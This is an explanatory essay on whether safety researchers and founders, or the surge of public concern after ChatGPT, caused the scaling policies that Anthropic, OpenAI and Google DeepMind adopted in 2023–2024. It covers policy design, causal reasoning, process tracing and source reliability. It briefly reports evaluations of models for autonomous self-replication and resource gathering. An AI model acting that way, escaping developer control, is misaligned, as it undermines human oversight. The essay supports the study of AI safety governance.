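# Did safety researchers and founders inside AI companies cause the scaling policies of 2023?

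## Scaling policies and the events of 2022 to 2024

A scaling policy is a published document in which an AI company sets out in advance which dangerous abilities would make a model too risky to train further or release, how it will test for them, and what safeguards it must have in place if the tests find them. Anthropic published such a policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, though no law required them to.

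Why AI companies adopted scaling policies in 2023 is disputed. One explanation is that they were responding to the surge of press, public and government concern about AI that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The other is that the policies came from people inside the companies and a group of outside evaluators who worked closely with them. These people had long believed that AI could cause catastrophes, and on this view they would eventually have produced such policies even without the surge of concern.

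Four organisations matter most. Safety staff who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as a rival firm, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Google DeepMind is Google's AI research laboratory, and its chief executive is Demis Hassabis. ARC Evals was a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. It started work in 2022 and has been independent since December 2023 under the name METR.

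### How a scaling policy works

A language model could become good enough to guide a terrorist through making a biological weapon. A user might then get that help by asking for it, or a thief might copy the model's weights, the numbers set in training that make up the model, and run it without the developer's safeguards. A company with a scaling policy promises to train such a model further only if it has secured the weights against theft, and to release it only if it has stopped the model from giving that help.

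An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place. The level of ability that triggers the commitment is called a capability threshold. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm.

*Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, the general proposal that ARC Evals (now METR) published in September 2023, used the bioweapon case to show what a developer would have to do if its protections fell short. A developer that could not block misuse would have to withhold the model even from its own staff. A developer that could not secure the weights would have to protect them as well as it could and stop building models that could help make bioweapons until its security had caught up.

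The proposal has five parts: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. The limits are observations that would show further scaling to be unsafe, such as a test in which the model gives real help with a weapon. After naming them, the company states which of its current protections it is relying on to contain the danger. It commits to a testing routine that will catch early warning signs promptly. It also says what it will do if a model crosses a limit before better protections are ready, including whether it is prepared to pause. Finally, it explains how outsiders can check that it is keeping its word and criticise changes to the policy before it adopts them. ARC Evals used "scaling" to include giving an existing model better tools or fine-tuning it, as well as training a bigger one.

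The thresholds can be fairly concrete. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rates a model "high" risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats if, for example, it gives meaningfully better help that would let anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, create such a threat. The company uses similar scales, from low to critical, for cyberattack, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. It scores each model before and after adding safeguards. It may release only models that score "medium" or lower after safeguards, and continue developing only those that score "high" or lower.

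The three companies' commitments differed in strictness. OpenAI named the score at which it would stop development. Anthropic wrote that its system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training if its models advance faster than its safety procedures. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), Google DeepMind promised to apply a mitigation plan when a model came close to a threshold. The plan would consist mainly of security and controls on release, and would take account of "the overall balance of benefits and risks". The announcement did not mention a pause.

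Later policies are often loose as well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as large as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

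ARC Evals expected voluntary commitments to fall short and described its proposal as a first step that "safety-concerned labs could take themselves", not as a substitute for regulation. It revised that passage in October 2023, after readers worried that it was offering a substitute. It also said that a company might, in some scenarios, keep scaling past its own limit if it had exhausted other means of stopping reckless competitors and told its employees, its board and the authorities that further scaling was no longer safe.

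### Timeline

- In August 2022 OpenAI finished training its model GPT-4 and began recruiting outside experts, more than 50 in the end, to look for dangers in it. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report on the model, the company also described a preliminary evaluation by the Alignment Research Center. The question was whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and the answer was that it probably could not yet.
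- On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, to broad media coverage according to MoFo's *GPT-4 Release*, a briefing by a law firm that has OpenAI as a client.
- On 22 March 2023 an advocacy group published an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, who now number more than 31,000, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories would not do so quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.
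- On 30 May 2023 Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined several hundred researchers and public figures in a one-sentence warning. They put the risk of human extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced.
- On 21 July 2023 President Biden hosted Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to announce a set of promises, listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies undertook to test their models before release, with some help from independent experts, and to guard unreleased weights.
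- On 19 September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models into safety levels that it modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens.
- On 26 September 2023 ARC Evals published its general proposal, under the same name.
- On 27 October 2023 leading AI companies published accounts of their safety practices. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, had asked for them the month before, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.
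- On 1 and 2 November 2023 governments, companies and researchers met at Bletchley Park in England for the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023*.
- On 18 December 2023 OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, in a version that it labelled a beta.
- On 17 May 2024 Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework. It covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the automation of AI research, and the company aimed to have it fully in operation by early 2025.
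- On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including all three signed the pledges in the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit, in France. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

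In late 2026 Anthropic still maintains its policy, with a list of safety goals that it revised in October (Anthropic, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August, after a model came near the critical level for cyberattack. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), California now requires large developers to publish and follow such a policy, New York has passed a similar law, and companies can use one to help show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act.

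### The puzzle

The order of events favours the attention surge as the explanation. All three policies came after ChatGPT, the pause letter and the White House commitments. Anthropic published its policy sixty days after the White House commitments and six weeks before the British summit, in the same month that Donelan asked the companies for their safety policies. OpenAI said its framework was part of how it was meeting its July commitments. Google DeepMind said it was following "Responsible Capability Scaling". The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists that phrase first among the nine areas on which British officials had asked companies to report. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul pledges.

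However, governments did not ask for scaling policies in July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which gives the full text of the promises, commits the companies to look for biological, chemical and cyber dangers, and for a model's capacity to copy itself. It does not commit them to any particular action if they find one, and it sets no capability threshold or condition on further training. Anthropic drew this contrast when it announced its own policy, saying that it would not release certain models if expert testers found a meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse, whereas a weaker commitment would have required only running the tests.

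The companies themselves credited the evaluators with that missing piece. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for "originating and spearheading" the broader framework that had inspired its approach, and ARC Evals credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the content. In December 2023, OpenAI acknowledged other organisations' work on Responsible Scaling Policies and linked to the ARC Evals proposal. OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* described the idea as "first introduced by METR". These acknowledgements are good evidence of where the design came from, but weaker evidence of why a company's leaders chose to adopt it in 2023, since a company under pressure will also adopt whatever plan is available.

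Insiders also influenced governments. The White House list included self-replication, which the Alignment Research Center had already tested GPT-4 for, although the published text does not identify who proposed the item. By late October 2023 the British government was recommending that companies say in advance at what level of dangerous capability they would slow or pause their work, and it noted that several were already doing so. At Seoul, Anna Makanju of OpenAI welcomed the new pledges as a way to spread practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year", in a statement printed in the UK Government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. So when governments made their demand just after Google DeepMind's framework appeared, they were partly asking for something that two of its rivals had already written.

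Some of the people behind the policies had worried about such dangers for years. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, long before Anthropic existed. He was writing a decade later, as the head of a company with a reputation for caution to protect, but he links to a June 2016 paper that supports the date. OpenAI's search for outside testers also began three months before ChatGPT came out. The evidence for Google DeepMind is thinner on this point. Anca Dragan, the first of the three authors who introduced its framework, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* as a Berkeley professor, and the laboratory's co-founder Shane Legg signed it too. Both signatures date from the middle of the surge, so they show what Dragan and Legg believed in 2023 but not how long they had believed it.

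Neither explanation accounts for the whole timeline. Worries that go back to 2016 do not explain why none of the three companies published a scaling policy until September 2023. The surge in attention does not explain why the policies contained a conditional promise to stop, which the White House had not secured in July, or why Anthropic published first, when Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had made the same commitments.

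## What it means to call insiders an independent cause

Insiders here are the companies' founders and safety staff, and the outside evaluators close to them. They were an independent cause of the scaling policies if the companies would have adopted such policies, in some form and by some date, without the surge of concern that followed ChatGPT.

That definition is too loose to test, because defenders of the claim could meet any objection by pointing to a vaguer policy or a later year. For evidence to count against it, they have to say which facts about the policies they credit to insiders, what the world would have looked like without the surge, and how similar a policy would have appeared there, and by when.

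### Five questions

People who ask what caused the policies may be asking different questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) describes one view on which a causal claim contains a hidden contrast, so that it says why one thing rather than another caused one outcome rather than another. Suppose Susan steals a bike from a shop that has every thief arrested. The police arrest her because she stole the bike rather than buying it, and they would also have arrested her for stealing a canoe. Similarly, whatever led Anthropic to publish in September 2023 rather than a year later may have had no bearing on why its policy contained a conditional promise to stop rather than only a promise to run tests.

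The question of what caused the policies therefore splits into five:

1. Who had the idea of tying further training to the results of dangerous-capability evaluations?
2. Who wrote the text, including its thresholds and promises?
3. Who approved it, and for what reasons?
4. Why did it come out when it did?
5. Why did other companies copy it?

Insiders could explain some parts of how a scaling policy came about and not others. ARC Evals, an outside group, is the obvious candidate for the source of the idea, since both Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged its work. Safety staff would probably have written such a technical document whatever their employer's reason for wanting one. But a draft becomes a policy only when someone with authority over the company's models and money agrees to it, so the two explanations differ most on why the policies were approved. At Anthropic, founders who feared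 a catastrophe also ran the company and could approve what their staff wrote. Safety staff elsewhere may have had to persuade executives with other priorities.

When one company copies a rival's policy, it is hard to tell why. Its safety staff may have used the rival's policy as an example to persuade their executives, which would be evidence that insiders were a cause. A government may have begun asking every company for the same thing, which would be evidence that the surge was a cause. Or the executives may not have wanted to look less careful than the rival, which would be evidence for insiders only if insiders had produced the policy that started the rivalry.

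### The world without the surge

The philosopher David Lewis thought of a cause as something that makes a difference. In his 1973 theory, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second, a relation called counterfactual dependence. Where chance plays a part, the first event need only have been much less likely without the second.

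Applying the test means imagining the world without the surge. Lewis's rule was to keep the past as it was until just before the event, and then to change as little as possible. In the imagined world, Anthropic exists, OpenAI has finished training GPT-4 and begun recruiting outside testers, and ChatGPT still comes out. Models keep improving and companies keep competing, but the press, the public and ministers take about as much notice as they had taken of earlier language models. Removing ChatGPT as well would be a mistake, because that would also remove some of the competition between the companies, and nobody could then tell whether a policy was missing because there was less alarm or because there was less competition.

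This scenario is a little unrealistic, because ministers would eventually take some notice of a popular chatbot. So the practical question is what the companies would have done if concern had stayed low through 2023 and then grown slowly.

A test of counterfactual dependence can also miss causes. In one problem case for Lewis's theory, two assassins aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and her partner, seeing her pull the trigger, holds his fire. Her shot caused the death, even though the dictator would have died without it because her partner would have fired. Similarly, the surge could have caused the scaling policies even if insiders would have produced them without it.

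Reiss (2009), in *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments, and Singular Causal Analysis in History*, argues that historians who ask what would have happened otherwise are looking for difference-makers, which are not always causes in the philosopher's sense. He thinks difference-makers suit historians' purposes better. They also suit this dispute, because someone who wants to know whether companies will keep their policies when public interest fades needs to know what the companies would have done without that interest.

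Lewis later widened his theory to cover when and how an event happens, as well as whether it happens. Critics replied that he now counted too many things as causes. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. Intuitively, the rain caused the delay but not the fire. The surge may likewise have changed the timing of the policies, by bringing them forward. It would then explain their dates, and perhaps some of their wording, but not why there were any policies at all.

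### Triggers, enabling conditions, common causes and backup causes

Suppose the manager of a swimming pool introduces a rule that the deep end closes whenever only one lifeguard is on duty. The rule could have several kinds of cause.

- A trigger sets off an outcome for which everything else is ready. The lifeguards have wanted the rule for years. A child nearly drowns on a Saturday, and the manager puts up the rule on the Monday.
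- An enabling condition makes the outcome possible without setting it off. The pool hired a second lifeguard last year. Before that, the rule would have closed the deep end permanently, and no manager would have accepted it.
- A common cause produces two things, so that one of them can look like the cause of the other. A heatwave fills the pool. Parents see the crowd and complain, and the lifeguards see the crowd and ask for the rule. The complaints come first, but the lifeguards would have asked, and the manager would have agreed, if every parent had kept quiet.
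- A backup cause would have brought about the outcome later if something else had not done so first. The pool's insurer plans to demand such a rule when the contract comes up for renewal in spring. The near-drowning produces the rule in July, so the insurer never has to ask.

The surge in public concern could have been a trigger, like the near-drowning, with insiders holding a plan ready. It could also have been an enabling condition, if insiders did the pushing and the surge only made executives willing to listen. García-Montoya and Mahoney's *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* points out that a single event can both produce an outcome and enable it. It judges how necessary an event was by how much else about the world would have to change for the outcome to happen without it. Very little would have to change if Anthropic's leaders already wanted a policy and lacked only time to finish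 it, but a great deal would if they had repeatedly refused one.

Rapid progress in AI is the most likely common cause of public alarm and insider concern. The models that alarmed newspaper readers could also alarm the people who tested them, and the testers saw them first. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. If progress drove both, the policies could have followed closely after the surge even if the surge contributed nothing. Under Lewis's rule, the right comparison keeps the progress and removes only the public reaction. The rule excludes the argument that without the surge AI could not have been advancing very fast, and that insiders would have had little to worry about, because that argument changes the past to remove the surge.

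Insiders would count as an independent cause even if the surge triggered all three policies, as long as they would have secured similar policies later without it. This makes the claim hard to check, because a backup cause that was never needed leaves few records.

A second wave of public alarm could have been a backup as well. *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (Goertz and Levy, 2005) describes a similar dispute about the First World War. Some scholars argue that without the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, Europe's rivalries would soon have produced another crisis to set off the war. The paper quotes the American official McGeorge Bundy's remark that "Pleikus are streetcars", meaning that anyone waiting for an attack like the one on the American base at Pleiku, in Vietnam, would soon get one. Richard Ned Lebow argues instead that the assassination changed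 the situation in Vienna and Berlin in six ways, all of them probably necessary for war, and that the opportunity for war lasted only about two years.

Insiders count as an independent cause only if their own efforts brought about the scaling policies. Showing that the policies would have come eventually is not enough. If ChatGPT had gone largely unnoticed, a later model or a serious cyberattack might have caused the same alarm in 2024, and companies might have published scaling policies in response. Insiders would then deserve no more credit for the timing than they do now.

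Goertz and Levy explain that when an outcome needed two causes, people tend to give more weight to the rarer one. If a house with a gas leak explodes when a smoker lights a cigarette, people blame the leak, because the smoker has lit thousands of cigarettes before. On an oil rig, where gas is often present, they blame the cigarette. For scaling policies, which cause was rarer depends on the comparison. Long-held fear of catastrophe may have been rarer across companies than exposure to the surge, which makes insiders look like the explanation. But the surge was the rarer of the two across years, so comparing years makes it seem more important.

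The two causes are also connected, because insiders helped create the surge. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the extinction warning of May 2023. If that warning interested ministers, and their interest led companies to publish policies, then insiders caused the policies through the surge, not independently of it.

### Strong, moderate and weak versions

*Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) recommends that when two causes may both have contributed, researchers write a range of hypotheses that give each cause more or less credit. The claim about insiders has three versions of differing strength.

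On the strong version, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have published the same policies on about the same dates without the surge. On the moderate version, insiders would still have secured similar policies, but later or at fewer companies. On the weak version, no company would have published a scaling policy without the surge until a law required one, and insiders shaped only the content, which is why the policies contained capability thresholds and if-then commitments. The weak version makes insiders a cause of the policies, but not an independent one.

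The moderate version needs a deadline and a standard of similarity, or nothing could refute it. A reasonable test is whether at least one of the three companies would have published, by the end of 2024, a capability threshold and what it would do if a model reached that threshold. A private rule would not count, because outsiders could not hold the company to it.

### Process tracing

Nobody can rerun 2023 without the surge, so researchers have to use a method designed for single events, called process tracing. They work out what evidence each rival explanation should have left, such as drafts, dates, meetings and changes of mind, and then look for it.

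In a hoop test, researchers look for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true. A murder suspect who was in another city at the time fails the test and is ruled out, but being in town does not prove guilt. In a smoking-gun test, they look for evidence that would be very hard to explain any other way. Finding a suspect with the smoking gun is strong evidence of guilt, but a suspect without one may still be guilty.

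The strong version faces a severe hoop test. It fails unless the companies had settled on a policy, and roughly on its date, before outside pressure could affect their plans. The moderate version requires only that someone with the power to approve a policy was willing to do so without that pressure. A smoking gun for the strong version would be board minutes from October 2022 recording that the board had approved a policy and set a date for publishing it. A smoking gun for the surge would be a message in which a chief executive said that the company was adopting a policy only because ministers expected one.

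| Version | Traces to expect if it is true | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Approved plans from before the surge; a timetable that did not move when governments made requests | A company that started or hurried its policy to meet a government date |
| Moderate | Leaders who wanted binding limits before the surge; staff working on them without outside prompting; earlier adoption where such people had more power | Leaders who turned the idea down until governments took an interest |
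| Weak | Insiders' ideas in the text, but approval only after outside pressure | Approval before the pressure began, or government documents that had already set out the same content |

Few real traces pass or fail a test so clearly. Fairfield and Charman would drop the named tests, because evidence's support for an explanation is always a matter of degree. They instead ask how likely a trace would be if each explanation were true.

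### A worked example

Take the claim that similar policies would have appeared by the end of 2024 without the surge, and the rival claim that they would not. The numbers below are invented to show the method. Each new trace changes the odds between the claims by a simple rule, a form of Bayes' theorem:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the trace if the claim is true ÷ probability of the trace if the rival is true)

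In this example, the odds that similar policies would have come anyway start at 1 to 1. The first trace is a conversation in late 2022 about what became Anthropic's policy. It has an assumed probability of 0.6 if similar policies would have come anyway and 0.3 if they would not. Dividing 0.6 by 0.3 gives 2, so the odds double to 2 to 1.

Anthropic published its scaling policy in the same month that the British government asked companies for their safety policies. We assign this timing a probability of 0.5 if the policies would have come anyway and 0.8 if they would not, a ratio of 0.625. Multiplying the earlier odds of 2 to 1 by this ratio gives odds of 1.25 to 1 that the policies would have come anyway, which is a probability of 1.25 ÷ 2.25, or about 56 per cent. The order in which we consider the evidence does not change the result.

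This is a very small shift. Fairfield and Charman cite the statistician I. J. Good's view that a shift from even odds to about 5 to 4, the same as the shift here, is the smallest that people can reliably quantify. They suggest calling evidence decisive when it is about a thousand times as likely under one explanation as under the other. The starting odds affect the result more than these two traces do. A sceptic who began at 1 to 3 would end at about 29 per cent, and a believer who began at 3 to 1 would end at about 79 per cent.

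The strength of the evidence also depends on the rival explanation. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a suspect's glove found at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence if the only other possible killer is a stranger, but much weaker if it is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it. Similarly, the figure of 0.3 for the conversation makes sense if the rival explanation is that insiders hardly mattered. On the weak version, insiders were developing the idea too, so the conversation might be just as likely as on the moderate one. Its probability would then be 0.6 on both versions, the odds would stay at 1 to 1, and the British request would lower them to 0.625 to 1, or about 38 per cent. A record of who approved the policy, and why, would distinguish the two versions better.

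Fairfield and Charman warn that such numbers are partly arbitrary in historical work. They are still useful for showing where two people disagree. For example, the two may start from different odds, or one may find the conversation much less surprising than the other does.

For testimony, Fairfield and Charman recommend treating the evidence as the fact that a person said something, rather than as what the person said. In their example, a president's adviser says that Congress passed a reform because the president had made a persuasive public appeal. The adviser might well say the same if the president's chief of staff had bribed members of Congress. A founder may likewise say that a policy grew out of long-held fears whether or not those fears were the reason for adopting it.

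Counting traces that share a source as if they were independent overstates the evidence. Suppose that an employee describes the late-2022 conversation in an interview, and that a newspaper and a podcast repeat the story. If each of the three reports doubled the odds, they would go from 1 to 1 up to 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. But once the employee has told the story, the newspaper and the podcast are about equally likely to repeat it whether or not the policies would have come anyway. The interview therefore raises the odds to 2 to 1, and the repetitions leave them roughly unchanged. The probability of each new trace should be calculated given the traces already counted.

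The overlap is often partial. If two employees who attended the same meeting describe it separately, the second account adds some evidence, since the two could have disagreed. It adds less than an outsider's account would, because the employees may have discussed the meeting since then and they share an interest in how their company looks.

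## The sources and how far each can be trusted

Most of what outsiders know about how the scaling policies began comes from people with a stake in how that history is told. Founders gain if the policies look like acts of principle. Critics have a stronger case against the companies if the policies were public relations. Evaluators depend on the companies for access to their models, and they gain if people believe evaluators mattered. These interests can distort the record even when everyone is honest, because people often remember the version of events that suits them.

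| Kind of source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published policies and their acknowledgements | What a company promised on a given date, and whom it credited | Why its leaders agreed |
| Archived copies of web pages | That a text was public by a certain day, and what the company changed later | Who wrote it, and when drafting began |
| Talks and posts from before September 2023 | That someone held an idea by then | Whether anyone with authority had accepted it |
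| Recollections by founders and staff | Who took part, and how they explain the policy now | Exact dates, and motives |
| Forum comments by former employees | Details of teams and conversations that no company has published | What people who stayed silent would have added |
| Sworn testimony and court exhibits | What people wrote privately at the time, and what they admit under questioning | Anything the lawyers had no reason to raise |
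| Securities filings | What a company will tell investors at the risk of a lawsuit | History that investors do not need |
| Reported books | How the accounts of many people compare | How good the unnamed sources are |

### Dates, versions and interests

A document from the time is usually better evidence than a memory, because its author did not yet know how things would turn out. Memory is especially unreliable about dates, and much of this dispute depends on which of two events came a few months before the other. In an online discussion of who started dangerous-capability evaluations, one commenter briefly allowed that they might have begun at Anthropic, after misreading the date a researcher joined the company.

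Companies also rewrite their pages. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. The 2023 policy sorted models by safety level, but this version has notes on those levels in an appendix. The changelog dates each version but does not show how long the drafting took. ARC Evals revised its proposal's passage on regulation in October 2023, so an archived copy is needed to see what companies could have read there in September.

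Talks and posts from before September 2023 were not shaped by hindsight, but hindsight affects which of them people find. Someone looking for early signs of scaling policies will find the proposals that resemble them and overlook others from the same years that were never adopted. An early post is therefore good evidence that the idea existed, but weak evidence that it was likely to be adopted.

Beth Barnes, who founded ARC Evals (now METR) after working at OpenAI, wrote in a forum comment that METR had published a post partly to dispel the idea that it officially oversaw all the leading companies. Her comment deserves extra weight because it went against her own interest in making METR look influential. Barnes also sold her OpenAI shares to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work, which removes a financial motive, though she still has a professional one.

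It can be hard to tell whether a company's statement goes against its own interest. When Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for the framework behind its policy, it gave away credit but also made the policy look like the work of independent experts. OpenAI's acknowledgement is slightly better evidence of where the idea came from, because OpenAI was crediting a proposal that a rival had adopted first.

Founders' general statements about their motives are much weaker evidence. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints an October 2026 post in which Dario Amodei replied to a critic, Nathan Calvin. "Our strategy has always been what I've called the 'race to the top'," Amodei wrote, meaning that Anthropic would raise standards across the industry by showing that a company could build AI responsibly. He would probably have written this even if the policy had begun as a defence against regulation,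 so it is very weak evidence of what caused the policy. He also listed measures that had disadvantaged Anthropic, but these came from the previous year and are evidence of the company's priorities in 2026 rather than in 2023.

Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, argues that talking loudly about safety risks is good publicity for Anthropic. It probably is, but a company can adopt a policy for other reasons and still get good publicity from it. A critic who treats every decision that hurts the company as advertising also makes the charge impossible to refute.

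Anthropic's founders have recorded a conversation about their policy, but each could hear what the others said, so it is closer to one account than to several. This lack of independence is harder to spot in journalism that relies on unnamed people. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) draws on three former employees and two other people familiar with the company. Several former employees told Nolan that the founders left OpenAI mainly because its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and some added that personal conflict between Altman and Amodei played a part. This account is more believable than the official one because it is less tidy, but readers cannot tell which of these people saw the split themselves and which heard about it later from colleagues.

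Two journalistic books about OpenAI came out in 2025, Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*. Altman gave interviews for Hagey's book, a biography of him. OpenAI did not cooperate with Hao, who is much more critical of the company. If both books describe an event the same way, that is some evidence that the account is accurate, unless both got it from the same person. Neither is likely to help much in establishing who approved the policies at Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

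### What former staff were free to say

In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to disparage the company and to keep that promise secret. People who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then began releasing former staff from the promise.

Barnes had signed one of these agreements. She wrote afterwards that, as far as she could recall, fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions, and that she had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. Signing probably still had some effect, because she wanted AI companies to trust her with confidential information. OpenAI told her in an informal email that it would release her, but she was unsure whether the email was legally binding, because the original agreement required both parties to sign any change.

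She thinks other pressures did more to keep people quiet. Confidentiality agreements cover anything an employee observed inside the company, so the non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information. Companies also have informal power, since they can lose interest in working with a critic or make life harder for the critic's colleagues. And many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

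Confidentiality is the bigger obstacle to learning how the scaling policies began, since who wrote a draft and who resisted it are internal matters. It restricts employees more than a company's leaders, who can decide to tell their own side. Suppose that OpenAI's executives had rejected a scaling policy in early 2023 and changed their minds once governments took an interest. The employees who knew would have had the most reason to keep quiet, so their silence before May 2024 is weak evidence that this didn't happen. They could speak more freely after OpenAI released them, but by then they were relying on memory.

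Anthropic also had non-disparagement clauses in some agreements with departing staff. One of its founders later called the wording ambiguous, but former employees disputed that.

Barnes favoured a remedy in which companies would mark certain public statements and employees could anonymously attach caveats or contradictions for everyone to read. This would also have helped historians. She thought a promise to pause at a given level of capability was an excellent candidate for marking.

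### The record of Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company, Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024. He accused them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The lawyers showed emails, diary entries and text messages, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Such private records are normally the best evidence of motive.

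The coverage of Musk v. Altman contains very little about the origin of the Preparedness Framework. The exhibits from 2015 to January 2018 in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) predate the framework by years. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported a day of testimony about safety and governance in detail, but included nothing on who proposed the framework or why OpenAI adopted it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* mentions the framework only as something that OpenAI publishes.

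The gap is unsurprising because neither side needed to establish who had drafted a safety policy in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's lawyer told the jury in closing that Musk had not shown any strings attached to his donations. The gap is therefore not evidence that OpenAI has no relevant records.

Among the early exhibits, two emails from Altman to Musk in 2015 come closest to a scaling policy. In October Altman suggested a safety board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. As The Verge describes them, the emails contain a condition on release but no test or capability threshold. They are strong evidence that Altman could describe such a rule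 seven years before ChatGPT, but weaker evidence that he cared about it. Musk was worried about AI, and Altman, who was asking him for $100 million in the October exchange, may have wanted to please him.

In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive and that his stated reasons had changed. They wrote this during a fight over control of the company, and their doubts concerned a job title rather than safety. Still, those doubts are a reason not to fully trust his later explanations of company policy.

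Court testimony has the advantage that hostile lawyers can test it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee called by Musk's side, agreed under questioning that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own company, xAI, according to TechCrunch. Her answer is more credible because it hurt the side that had called her, though she called it a "speculative opinion". Achiam, an OpenAI witness, admitted to owning more than $10 million of the company's equity, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Musk also had an interest, though he presented himself in court as a champion of AI safety. OpenAI replied that he had been happy with a for-profit company when he expected to control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

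Lawyers also choose what a jury hears. Both sides played recorded testimony from Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI board member. Musk's lawyers used passages in which she described the board's doubts about Altman's honesty, and OpenAI used her testimony to show that its leaders believed they needed huge outside investment.

Some of what sounds like evidence was hypothetical. David Schizer, a nonprofit expert whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, said that a board could not accept the release of a model without a safety review. The Mendocino Voice explained that he was responding to facts Musk's lawyer hoped to prove. He had no firsthand knowledge of whether OpenAI had skipped a review.

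### Anthropic's S-1

An S-1 is the document a company files with American regulators before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026. A company is liable for false statements in the filing that matter to investors and for omissions that would mislead them. Lansing overstates this duty in writing that companies are legally bound to tell the whole truth in such filings. Leaving out how a safety policy came about three years earlier would hardly mislead investors, so such an omission wouldn't suggest that Anthropic had anything to hide.

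Anthropic's IPO filing discusses risk at length, but its purpose is to inform investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it has little on the risks to everyone else. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), the company lists its Responsible Scaling Policy among the measures it will use against dangers such as weapons development and cyberattack, which concerns the policy's present use rather than its origin. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, goes through the filing under 35 headings, none about the policy's origin, though he says he skipped much that he found uninteresting. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic later added text on AI safety in an amended version.

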